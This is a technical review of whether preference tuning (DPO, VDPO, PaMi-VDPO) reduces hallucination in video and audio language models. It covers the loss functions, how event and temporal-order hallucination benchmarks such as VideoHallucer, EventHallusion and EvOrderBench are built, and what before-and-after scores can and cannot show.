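# Measuring whether preference alignment reduced hallucination in video and audio models

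## What it means to say that preference tuning reduced hallucination

Video and audio language models take a recording and a written question and answer in text. Their answers sometimes include events, objects or sounds that the recording does not support, which researchers call hallucination. One common remedy is preference tuning, which uses a set of pairs to train a model to favour the better of two responses (or the better-matching of two inputs). Papers that apply it usually report that the tuned model scores higher on a hallucination test than the base model (the same model before tuning). The score can rise because the model makes better use of the recording, but it can also rise for other reasons.

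### How a recording becomes text

A video language model works from a sample of frames. A vision encoder, which is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, processes those frames, and a smaller network called the projector converts the result into visual tokens, vectors of the same kind as the ones that represent pieces of words inside a language model. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) writes the chain as

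$$Z = \Pi(E(U(F)))$$

where $F$ is the set of sampled frames, $U$ the step that cuts them into patches, $E$ the encoder, $\Pi$ the projector and $Z$ the visual tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question and generates the answer one token at a time, each time from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

Much of a video can be lost before it reaches the language model. Video-LLaVA, an early open model, takes 8 frames per clip and LLaVA-OneVision takes at most 32, according to *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025). Eight frames from a two-minute clip is one frame every fifteen seconds, so a short event can fall between two of them. Newer systems can take more frames. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of 400 seconds of video at one frame per second. But many systems also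 compress the tokens, which can erase small objects, short events and precise timestamps, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Time often reaches the language model as text. In the design described in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder treats every frame as a separate image, and a written timestamp precedes that frame's tokens.

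Audio models have the same three parts, an encoder, an adapter and a language model, as *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) lays out. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or about 62 tokens for ten seconds. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) describes a model that processes sound in 30-second chunks and passes the result to a language model pretrained only on text. Text pretraining matters for hallucination because it gives the language model strong expectations about which words follow which, so it can write a fluent sentence whether or not the audio tokens support it. These expectations, which come from text statistics alone, are usually called the language prior.

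### Hallucination and grounding

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines video hallucination as coherent, plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence in the video. It divides hallucination into distortion, where the evidence is present but the answer gets its order, duration, count or identity wrong, and fabrication, where there is no clear visual evidence. For example, "The person is standing up" is a distortion if the clip shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if the clip shows no change of posture. A clip can fail to support fabricated content without contradicting it, so this report needs a slightly wider working definition, in which hallucination is any content in a model's answer that the video or audio does not support.

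Grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the video or audio contains. A lack of grounding is easy to confuse with hallucination. *OmniDPO* (2025) describes a model that hallucinates by answering "yes" to a question about speech when the audio is silent, because people in videos often speak. If the people were speaking, the same "yes" would be correct and would pass a test of correctness, but it would depend on the audio no more than before. One clip can reveal a hallucination, but measuring grounding requires checking how the answers change when the recording changes.

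### The DPO loss

*LLaVA-Mini* (2025) reports that Video-LLaVA, on a clip of a celebration, described a group of men playing soccer on a field beforehand, an event that the model had invented. A preference pair based on that case could look like this:

- Clip: people celebrating.
- Faithful description: "People celebrate together."
- Description with an invented event: "A group of men play soccer on a field, and then people celebrate together."

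The most used way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text models. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to imitate human judgments and then tuned the language model against it; DPO needs no such model. With the video written in as an input, as in *AVC-DPO* (2025), a paper on video captioning, the loss is

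$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad\text{where}\quad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)}$$

with these symbols:

- $v$ is the video (or audio) and $q$ the question.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
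- $\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the base model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely tuning holds the model to the reference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used 0.1 for image models.
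- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is a response's current probability divided by its probability when tuning began. At the start it equals 1 for both responses, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the faithful description and halves that of the soccer description. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss would be the same if the faithful description became half as probable and the soccer description an eighth as probable, because it depends only on $\rho(y_w)$ divided by $\rho(y_l)$. Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in image models, where the likelihood of the preferred response often goes down during DPO.

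### Why the loss does not force the model to use the video

The same clip $v$ appears in all four probabilities (two for each response), so the loss compares two responses and never two videos. One can push this further with a result from Rafailov and colleagues. They show that the best model for a given reward, under a penalty for drifting from the reference, is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take a reward $s(q,y)$ that depends on the question and the wording of the response but ignores the video:

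$$\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)=\frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,\exp\big(s(q,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(v,q)$ is just the number that makes the probabilities sum to one (not the visual tokens from earlier). Substitute this into the loss and both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $Z$ cancel. For each pair what remains is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(q,y_w)-s(q,y_l)\big)$$

and the video is gone. For the soccer pair, $s$ could simply favour short responses, or responses that mention one event instead of two. If the rejected responses across the whole dataset tend to be longer or busier than the preferred ones, a rule like that will lower the loss on most pairs.

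A model tuned this way still depends on the video, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. But for a given question, tuning shifts the log-odds between any two responses by an amount that is the same for every clip.

The loss leaves this loophole open, but the data can close it. If the dataset also has a clip that does show a soccer match followed by a celebration, with the same two descriptions but the opposite preference, $s$ would have to rank each description above the other, which is impossible. Only the video can then settle which description is better. Whether a dataset contains enough of these reversed pairs has to be checked empirically. In *P²-DPO*, a paper on image models, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state that existing preference pairs are often "vision-agnostic". In *PaMi-VDPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that, for video, training on responses may favour linguistic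 style over agreement with the picture, and their method keeps the response fixed and varies the video instead.

The best-known experiment on this point used an image model. Wang and colleagues tuned Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from zero to six, ordinary DPO with the images raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28. The version tuned without images scored about the same, if anything slightly higher, so the images contributed almost nothing to that gain. But the gain was small, and one 3-billion-parameter image model can't settle the question for video or audio.

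Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Blindness in DPO* that the DPO objective never rewards a larger preference margin when the model gets more context. They also measured the margins of image models with and without an added caption and found that, after training with DPO or either of two variants, the caption made hardly any difference. Both conditions included the image, so this measurement tests the use of extra text and is only indirect evidence about the use of the image.

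### Three explanations of a higher score

If a tuned model beats its base model on a hallucination test, the hoped-for explanation is better grounding, meaning that its answers depend more on the recording. If that is right, most of the gain should disappear when the video or sound is removed. Accuracy should improve both on questions whose true answer is "yes" and on those whose true answer is "no". The answer should change when the relevant event is edited, but not when something irrelevant is. The gain should also carry over to tests of the same ability that look quite different.

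A second possibility is that the model's answering habit changed. On yes/no questions, this means a shift in answer bias, the tendency to say "yes" (or "no") regardless of the input. Of the 19 video benchmarks that Huang and colleagues tabulate, 14 include such questions. In free descriptions, the equivalent is shorter text, since a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, though longer text can also raise a score if the scoring rewards detail. If this explanation is right, the tuned model should answer "no" more often across the board, including when "yes" is correct, and its descriptions should contain fewer correct details as well as fewer invented ones. The same shift should appear when the video is blank.

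Wang and colleagues modified DPO with a term that contrasts images and a term that helps keep the preferred response likely, and tested it on AMBER, an image benchmark that measures object coverage as well as hallucination. For Bunny, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, while object coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. Some of that improvement may well come from descriptions that mention less. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5% and coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so lower coverage can't be the reason there.

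Habit and grounding can also be hard to separate in principle. A base model might have log-odds of "yes" of +3 when the event is in the video and +1 when it is not, so it answers "yes" both times. If tuning lowers the log-odds by 2 for every clip, they become +1 and −1, and both answers are right. The answers now track the video better, and removing the video would eliminate the gain, as it would if grounding had improved. But the gap between the two cases is still 2. Tuning has made the answers reflect a distinction the base model already made, which is useful to anyone who relies on them, but it has not improved the model's ability to tell the two videos apart. Detecting this requires comparing answer probabilities as well as counting correct answers.

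The remaining explanation is that the model fits one benchmark. It may have learned the benchmark's answer format, question templates, typical clips or even its test items. If so, the gain should be large on tests that resemble the preference data and small on others, and it should shrink when the questions are reworded or the videos come from new sources.

In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) tuned Qwen2-Audio on the training part of DCASE 2025, a multiple-choice audio dataset, and evaluated it on separate questions from the same dataset. Validation accuracy rose from 56.0% to 71.4%. It still reached 68.9% without the loss term that contrasts intact with distorted audio, so 12.9 of the 15.4 points did not need that term. The model received the intact audio either way, so it may have learned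 to use the sound better even without the term. It may equally have learned how DCASE questions tend to go, and these results don't show which. *AVC-DPO* reports removing videos from its training data that also appear in its evaluation benchmark. This is only a partial safeguard, because the training and benchmark captions may still share a style.

All three explanations can be true of one model at once, and a single gain may be part one and part another.

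### Construct validity and the evidence that bears on it

In measurement theory, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. For benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its core to two criteria from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Convergent validity requires that different measures of the same property agree, so a real gain on one hallucination test should also appear on others. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not simply follow some other property, so a hallucination score should not just follow the rate of "no" answers, the length of the text or familiarity with the format.

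Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. They excluded benchmarks that require video or audio, so these figures are only background for hallucination tests of video and audio models.

Six kinds of evidence can help tell the explanations apart. One uses paired probes, in which the model answers two yes/no questions about the same item. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other, and the pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right.

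| Evidence | If grounding improved | If the answering habit changed | If the model fits one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after tuning, on several tests | Gains across tests of the same ability | Gains where the new habit scores well, losses elsewhere | Gain mostly on the test closest to the training data |
| Pattern of yes/no answers, including paired probes | Better separation of true from false questions | "No" (or "yes") becomes more common on both | Better separation mainly on familiar question types |
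| Video or sound removed, cut down or reordered | Gain shrinks | The shift in answers remains | Gain partly remains if the question text gives the answer away |
| Free-form answers scored by a model judge (a language model that grades them) | Fewer invented events, as many correct ones | Length and number of claims change too | Gain depends on the judge or prompt |
| Overlap between preference data and test set | Gain survives removal of shared material | Gain mostly survives | Gain shrinks |
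| Controlled changes to the input | Answer follows the changed event | Answer often stays the same | Answer follows only familiar kinds of change |

No single row is decisive. A model that has learned what one collection of clips looks like loses its gain when the video is removed, and so does a better-grounded model. Distinguishing them requires a test on clips from a different source.

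## How event and temporal-order hallucination tests are built

A hallucination test can ask a model whether claims about a clip are true and count how often it answers correctly. This is easier than having the model describe the clip freely, because a person or another model would then have to read every description for mistakes. But a model can judge some claims without the video. For example, it can reject "the man dries the car before he washes it" because people usually wash a car before they dry it. Each of the main test suites prevents some ways of answering without the evidence, but not others.

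### Two questions about one fact

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoHallucer*, used paired probes, which count as correct only if both answers are right. The "basic" question in each pair describes something that the video supports, and the "hallucinated" one puts false or unsupported content in its place. The suite has 948 videos and 200 pairs in each of five categories:

- Objects and their relations. The clips come from two datasets with labelled objects and interactions. Templates produce the basic questions, and annotators write false alternatives that would look similar.
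- Time. The clips come from ActivityNet Captions, a dataset that gives a description, a start time and an end time for each event. Templates produce both questions.
- Details such as counts, on-screen text and scenery. Annotators compare two similar clips and write questions about a difference between them.
- Facts that are true but missing from the video. For 150 of the 200 videos, annotators cut the final steps off a cooking or how-to video and then wrote a question about a missing step. The rest are lectures.
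- Claims that are false in general. The videos and basic questions are the same as for the true-but-missing facts, but annotators put false information into the hallucinated questions.

In VideoHallucer's time category, 75 pairs test which of two events comes first, 75 test which lasts longer, and 50 test whether an event happens at the beginning or the end of the video. Each order pair consists of the questions "Does X happen earlier than Y?" and "Does X happen later than Y?", and the two events must be at least a tenth of the video apart. Because order pairs make up only 75 of the suite's 1,000, the overall score can rise a lot without any change on them.

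Pairing the questions stops a model from scoring well by agreeing with everything, because both answers in a pair must be correct. Video-ChatGPT, an early open model, answered every basic question about time correctly and every hallucinated one incorrectly, so it scored zero on time questions. Random answers would get 25% of pairs right, and nine of the twelve models with detailed results on time scored below that.

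On the order pairs, however, a model can score above 25% without using the video. If it picks an order from the wording alone and answers both questions consistently with that order, it gets both right or both wrong. A blind guess then succeeds half the time, and more often if the model picks the more typical order. Preference tuning could teach a model this consistency, so a gain from 25% to 50% on order pairs would not show that the model had started to use the video better.

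The questions about true-but-missing facts are ambiguously worded. The template for how-to videos is "Based on the video, should we {step} when we {target}?", and a cook who knows the recipe might reasonably say yes even though the video stops before that step. LLaMA-VID, another open model, correctly answered 98% of the basic questions in this category but only 2.5% of the hallucinated ones. It may have ignored the video, or it may have interpreted the question as one about cooking in general. Across the whole suite, three human evaluators got 85% of pairs right, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o, the best model Wang and colleagues tested. The evaluators agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.557), so some items are probably ambiguous.

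### Events that go against expectation

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, set out to catch two causes of error. One is the language prior. The other is an association that models pick up from captioned images, for example that a person next to a bicycle is riding it. They collected 400 mostly short videos from the internet, blurred any captions printed on them, and wrote 711 questions. The videos fall into three groups:

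- Rare events throughout. In one clip, several people stand in the traffic lane while a car is on the zebra crossing. The question is whether the car is in the lane and the pedestrians are on the crossing, and the answer is no.
- Rare events mixed with common ones. A woman paddles along on a board and then falls into the water. The question is "Did any accident or anything unexpected happen in the video?", and the answer is yes.
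- Common events with misleading questions. A man kneels and works on a bicycle wheel. The question is whether he is riding the bicycle, and the answer is no.

A clip entered the suite as a rare event only if all three annotators agreed that the event was uncommon. The yes/no score depends only on the first word of the model's answer. For rare-event clips, the model also has to describe the video in detail, and GPT-4o compares the description with a reference event.

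A high yes/no score would show that the model does not simply report the most familiar event for the objects in view, which is a meaningful result on a clip like the one with the zebra crossing. But the test's design also creates patterns that tuning could exploit. When a question names a familiar event, that event usually did not happen, so a bias towards "no" raises the score. Every mixed clip also contains a surprise by design, so "yes" should always be the right answer to questions about accidents or anything unexpected.

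For mixed clips, the judge checks only whether a description mentions the unexpected event. GPT-4o answered 92.75% of the yes/no questions about these clips correctly, but only 41.97% of its descriptions passed. The lower figure reflects what GPT-4o left out, not what it invented. A model that learned to write longer descriptions might well pass more often, but it might also invent more.

### Clips that look alike

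*VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) contrasts two similar videos, whereas VideoHallucer and EventHallusion mostly contrast true and false wordings of a question. It takes pairs of clips from three captioned datasets, selecting those that score as very similar (above 0.9) with CLIP or SigLIP, two encoders trained to match images with captions, but as clearly different (below 0.6) with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Most video models use a CLIP-type encoder, so they could easily confuse the two clips.

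GPT-4 then extracted the action in each clip from its caption, four people removed unclear pairs, and a program generated the questions. Nine people checked the questions and corrected about 11% of them. The final suite has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions.

Most of the questions (8,250) concern actions. In the yes/no version, the model gets the same question about both clips, for example whether the main action is turning the steering wheel. The correct answer is yes for one clip and no for the other, so the model can't work out which is right from the question alone. This pairing is the test-time equivalent of the reversed preference pairs that close the loophole in the DPO loss. A high score on these questions would be good evidence that the model's answers depend on the video, at least for recognising one action in a short clip.

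Comparing such scores between papers takes care, because the scoring rule in Li and colleagues is not entirely clear. According to their text, a model must answer correctly on both clips, but their formula counts individual questions, and their supplement adds a stricter "pair" score. Even the main score probably requires right answers on both clips. A model that always says "yes" would get half of the individual answers right, yet Video-ChatGPT scored 9.5% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 26.6%. On the stricter score they got 0.19% and 12%. If a tuned model were scored by one rule and a base model by the other, the difference in rules could look like a large effect of tuning.

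Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *MHBench* from clips with similar objects but different movement. They chose 20 actions that have clear opposites. For each one, they gathered 20 videos of the action, 20 of its opposite, and 20 in which the objects are present but nobody completes either action, for a total of 1,200. For example, one clip shows somebody rolling up a sheet of paper, another shows somebody unrolling it, and in a third the paper just lies there. Some clips come from Something-Something v2 (a dataset of short, simple actions with objects), some come from the internet, and volunteers filmed the rest.

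For a clip of rolling, the model must answer yes to rolling and no to unrolling. For a clip with no completed action, it must reject the action and confirm that neither action is happening. The paired score again requires both answers to be right. A separate multiple-choice version offers the action, its opposite and "neither".

A high paired score would show that the model can tell which way a movement goes and whether anyone finishes it, but not that it can follow a sequence of events. For many of these actions, the first and last frames are enough to answer correctly. For example, when someone rolls up a sheet of paper, it starts flat and ends as a tube.

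### Which event came first

*VIDHALLUC* also has 600 questions about order. For each one, Li and colleagues joined two consecutive clips from the source video in their original order. The model gets the names of two actions and has to sort them by time. If it detects only one, it should return that one. In their example, action A is "cleaning the sinks" and action B is "placing a bottle with blue liquid", and B comes first.

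Because the clips keep their original order, a model can use knowledge of how such activities usually go, such as chopping before frying in a cooking video, to guess the answer from the text. Joining every pair in both orders would have removed that advantage, because the same guess would be right for one order and wrong for the other. Li and colleagues joined clips in both orders only for a separate test about scene changes.

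Allowing models to answer with a single action also makes gains harder to interpret. Close to half of the models' mistakes consisted of reporting just one action. A model that always gives an order would score about 50% by chance, but PLLaVA, an open model, scored only 16.5% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 21.3%. Preference tuning could raise either score by around 30 points just by teaching the model to name both actions every time. GPT-4o scored 82% and humans 90.2%. Always naming both actions can't by itself explain gains in that range, although they could still come partly from guessing the order in which actions typically occur.

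Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *VidHal*, replaced yes/no questions with ranking. They took 1,000 videos from four existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write three captions for each, one faithful, one mildly hallucinated and one severely hallucinated. Other language models and the researchers themselves then filtered the captions. The suite covers actions, directions, objects, attributes and the order of events, and its videos about order contain at least three events. One of the examples that GPT-4o received as a guide goes like this:

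- Faithful: a person puts a bottle, a book and a pencil case in a bag, in that order.
- Mild: the person puts in the book, then the bottle, then the pencil case.
- Severe: the person puts in the pencil case, then the book, then the bottle.

The model under test ranks all three captions at once or, in an easier version, compares them two at a time. The score adapts a measure that engineers use to grade search results:

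$$\text{score}=\frac{D-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}},\qquad D=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{r_j}{\log(j+1)}$$

Here $j$ is the position in the model's ranking, and $r_j$ is 3 if the caption in that position is faithful, 2 if it contains the mild hallucination and 1 if it contains the severe one. $D_{\max}$ is the value of the perfect ranking and $D_{\min}$ that of its reverse. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average. A ranking that only swaps the two false captions gets 0.87, and one that only swaps the faithful caption with the mild hallucination gets 0.63. A model can therefore score well above chance while regularly preferring a false description to a true one.

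The severity ranking of the false captions is also debatable in places. In another of the guide examples, a yellow ball is described as red in the mild caption and blue in the severe one, and it is hard to see why blue is the worse mistake. When human annotators ranked the captions for 100 of the videos, the majority agreed with the intended ranking in 87% of cases.

The test format strongly affects some models' scores. LongVU, an open model, scored 0.846 when it compared captions in pairs but 0.453, which is below chance, when it ranked three at once. The pairwise score shows that it could tell many of the captions apart, so the low score must come largely from trouble with the ranking task. A preference-tuned model that only learned to produce rankings properly would therefore show a big gain on the ranking test.

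Choong and colleagues acknowledge that their suite tests whether a model recognises hallucinations in captions it is given, not whether it hallucinates in its own text. They argue that methods that help with one have generally helped with the other. That may be true of the methods they cite, but researchers who report only the ranking score have not checked whether it holds for their own model.

The long-video suite ELV-Halluc focuses on a further kind of error, in which a model reports something the video does contain but assigns it to the wrong event. In a news programme, a model might attach footage from one story to another. A model can make this error even if it recognises every object and action, so a high score would suggest that it keeps track of which details belong to which event. VERHallu tests relations between events, such as order and cause, while MESH covers smaller units,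 including objects, people's features, and who performs which action.

### Objections to reversed videos and order questions

EventHallusion (Zhang et al.) criticizes two earlier tests of temporal understanding. HallusionBench, a 2024 benchmark of images and short clips, includes four-frame clips played in reverse and asks whether the original event still happens. EventHallusion points out that reversed footage can differ from natural video, because not every event makes sense backwards. A model may fail on a clip of water rising back into a jug only because it has never encountered that kind of video. EventHallusion also objects to VideoHallucer's questions about chronology, arguing that judging the order of events already named in the question does not test whether a model understands complex events.

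The objection to reversed footage is fair for some clips, but reversal is the only design here that compares two clips with exactly the same frames. A model therefore can't get the answer from an object, the background or any single frame. If it answers differently for the two clips, it must be using the order of the frames.

For some actions, the reversed clip also looks natural. Before they built their benchmark, Kong and colleagues ran a pilot with 100 clips of single actions. They made a reversed version of each clip, so that opening a book became closing it, and a still version. They then asked eleven models whether the original action takes place in each of the three versions. No model got all three answers right for any clip. Some of these failures may come from the still versions, but it is hard to blame them all on unnatural footage when a reversed clip shows a hand closing a book.

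For *MHBench*, Kong and colleagues collected separate footage of the opposite actions. This avoids the oddness of reversed video, but two recordings can also differ in lighting, camera angle or background, so their frames don't match exactly. Reversed clips seem the better control when an action is reversible, but otherwise real footage of a different event is the only sensible choice.

Order questions test whether a model can tell which of two events came first. Both events did happen, so recognising them is not enough to answer, and Huang and colleagues count getting the order wrong as a form of hallucination. EventHallusion has no such questions, and a model could do well on it with a poor sense of order. Zhang and colleagues are right that a score on order questions is little evidence of general comprehension, and a wrong answer could also mean that the model missed one of the events.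 A more serious weakness is that typical orders are easy to guess, which designers could fix by including each pair of events in both orders.

### When the sampled frames do not settle the order

*VideoHallucer* and *VIDHALLUC* both assume that the model's input contains the answers to their order questions. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may not. Suppose the first frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the last frames show the lamp lit and the notebook open. If the model receives no frames from in between, it can tell that both changes happened but not which happened first.

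By their definition, frames establish the order of two actions only if they establish that both occurred and that one ended before the other began. Frames can establish that an action occurred by showing it or by showing a change of state that only this action could produce. A lamp that is lit at the end does not show that someone turned it on during the video, because it may have been lit before the first frame.

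The benchmark has 579 recorded episodes of people handling objects, each with a question about two actions. The question stays the same while the frames vary:

- H has four frames, including the ones that resolve the order.
- L has four frames without those, mostly from near the start and the end.
- K adds the two decisive frames to L.
- P adds two frames to L that are not meant to resolve anything.

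The model can answer with either order or with "unclear". H and L have the same number of frames, as do K and P, so a model can't succeed by answering "unclear" whenever it gets few frames. Claude drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each item. Feng and colleagues asked every question twice, with the labels A and B swapped, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. They also report joint scores, which give credit only when the model answers related inputs correctly together, because a model that always answers "unclear" would get a perfect score on the inputs that don't establish the order if those were scored alone.

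The evaluation covered sixteen open-weight configurations and three closed models. The best open models were nearly as accurate as the closed ones when the frames established the order of the two actions. When the order couldn't be determined from the frames, all three closed models answered "unclear" on at least 90% of inputs. The best open configuration did so on 83%, and only one other open configuration exceeded 70%. On these inputs, most open models answered "unclear" mainly when the frames showed neither action, and usually chose an order when the frames showed one or both. Those unsupported answers matched the true order more often than chance, so a forced-choice test would have given the models credit for them.

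The older suites probably contain some questions like this. The clips for *VIDHALLUC*'s order questions average 41 seconds, so a model that takes eight evenly spaced frames gets one about every five seconds. The frames in H are about as far apart, but the benchmark's designers selected them to include the decisive moments, which evenly spaced frames can miss. When they do, a forced-choice question rewards better guessing. Tuning that strengthened a model's expectations about the usual order of events would then raise its score, while tuning that taught it to answer that the frames don't show the order would lower its score, even though its answers would be better grounded. A comparison before and after tuning should at least use the same number of frames.

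EvOrderBench instructs the model not to infer an order from typical routines or from the position of objects alone. If two objects move between the same two frames and one ends up on top of the other, the right answer is still "unclear", although most people would guess. Some of the open models' errors may therefore come from not following these instructions closely rather than from failing to recognize what the frames contain.

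| Suite | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer | Whether a model accepts a true claim and rejects a false one about the same video, in five categories | Free descriptions; order makes up only 75 of 1,000 pairs, and typical orders are guessable |
| EventHallusion | Whether familiar events override what the video shows | Order of two named events; invented details in descriptions of mixed clips |
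| VIDHALLUC | Telling apart clips that look alike to common encoders; sorting two consecutive actions; changes of scene | Action pairs in both orders; the option to say that the frames don't settle the order |
| VidHal | Recognising and ranking false captions | Hallucinations in the model's own text |
| MHBench | Direction and completion of a single action | Sequences of several events; free descriptions |
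| HallusionBench (reversed clips) | Sensitivity to the order of identical frames | A fair test for events that make no sense backwards |
| EvOrderBench | Stating an order when the frames establish it and holding back when they don't | Free descriptions; events other than people handling objects |

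## Before-and-after scores for video models

The most direct evidence that preference tuning reduces hallucination comes from scoring the base model and the tuned model on the same test. Those two scores alone can't separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of extra training on similar material. Ding and colleagues' comparison for their method, PaMi-VDPO, is more informative than most because they also trained the same base model on the same examples in three other ways.

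### A fixed response and a changed video

Ordinary DPO gives the model one video and two responses. Ding and colleagues start from a simpler method, video DPO (VDPO), which takes an existing question and answer, keeps the answer and alters the clip. If $v'$ is the altered clip and $\rho(y\mid v)$ is the ratio from the DPO loss, computed for clip $v$, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y\mid v)}{\rho(y\mid v')}\right)$$

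Training lowers this loss by making the answer more probable given the original clip, or less probable given the altered one.

This largely closes the loophole in ordinary DPO. A reward $s(q,y)$ that ignores the video multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so it cancels, leaving only the normalising constants, $Z(v',q)/Z(v,q)$. A general preference for short or cautious answers is therefore no longer rewarded directly. But under VDPO, a model could still learn to recognise shuffled frames and make the stored answer less probable whenever it detects them. Its output would then depend on the video, but not on whether the answer is true.

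The results depend heavily on how the video is altered. Ding and colleagues tried slight crops, shuffled frames, reversed frames, a different frame rate, another clip from the same long video, and a clip from a different video. Using another clip from the same video raised the VideoHallucer score by 3.5 points, compared with only 1.0 for reversed frames, but lowered the score on general video tests by 1.1 points. The model learned little from clips that looked very different from the original, because it could distinguish them almost immediately.

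Similar clips are more useful, but the original answer may still be true of them. If the question is about where a cup stands, reversing the clip doesn't change the answer, yet the loss treats it as false. To test whether such false rejections do harm, Ding and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 questions about time, picked out by GPT-4o, and another on 3,000 random questions, using shuffled clips for both. Shuffling the frames should usually make the answer to a question about time wrong. The model trained on time questions hallucinated less and kept its general ability. The other model got worse on general tests, and its training was less stable.

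PaMi-VDPO replaces the single altered clip with several candidates, and gives more weight to those that change the model's output most:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Big[\log\rho(y\mid v)-\sum_i \alpha_i\log\rho(y\mid v'_i)\Big]\right),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the original clip and for candidate $i$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The output depends on the question as well as the clip, so a reversed clip should get a larger weight for a question about order than for one about the cup.

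In practice the weighting is mild. With natural logarithms, the divergence between two distributions can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Ding and colleagues use two candidates, so if the divergence is averaged over tokens, the weights lie between one third and two thirds, and a false rejection still gets at least a third of the weight. In their ablations, the hallucination gain was 5.3 points with the weights above and 4.6 with equal weights. With a single altered clip, the gain on VideoHallucer was only 2.6 points, so most of the improvement over VDPO seems to come from having a second candidate.

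### Five versions of one model

The base model in the main comparison is LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and the training data are about 10,000 questions with reference answers. One version received ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the reference answers more probable. For the DPO version, the base model answered the questions from altered clips, and GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the references. Answers scoring above 4 became preferred responses, and those scoring below 3 became rejected ones.

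| Version | VideoHallucer (both answers right) | EventHallusion, yes/no | EventHallusion, descriptions | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.5 | 61.3 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.1 | 66.0 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 69.9 | 31.7 | 67.6 |
| VDPO | 51.1 | 67.2 | 32.7 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8 | 67.9 | 38.5 | 68.2 |

The results suggest that PaMi-VDPO made the model better at using the video. It raised the model's VideoHallucer score by 5.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by 1.6, so exposure to the questions and answers alone doesn't account for the gain. PaMi-VDPO achieved this gain with altered clips that looked similar, but gained only 0.2 points with dissimilar ones, as one would expect if the model were learning to notice small differences. If the benefit came only from the wording of the answers,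 changing the clips should make little difference.

The gain also appeared with another base model and with different training clips. LongVA-7B's VideoHallucer score rose from 46.8 to 48.1 with DPO and to 50.9 with PaMi-VDPO. Trained on clips from the LLaVA-Hound preference dataset, LLaVA-OneVision scored 50.3 with DPO and 51.6 with PaMi-VDPO.

General ability also held up, but not under plain VDPO, which fell from 58.4 to 56.7 on Video-MME and from 64.8 to 63.3 on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding. Its NExT-QA score didn't change. Ding and colleagues attribute the drops to false rejections. They also write that DPO does worse on general tests, but in their results its average is slightly higher than the base model's. Stable general scores rule out broad damage, but they don't rule out a new tendency to say "no", because NExT-QA and TempCompass were run as multiple choice and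 Video-MME is multiple choice too.

On EventHallusion's yes/no questions, PaMi-VDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO, 67.9 against 69.9, and it also scored lower with LongVA, 72.9 against 74.6. Its lead on this suite comes from the free descriptions, which GPT-4o judges. On VideoHallucer, it improved only on the false questions and did slightly worse on the true ones, so the gain may come from answering "no" more often.

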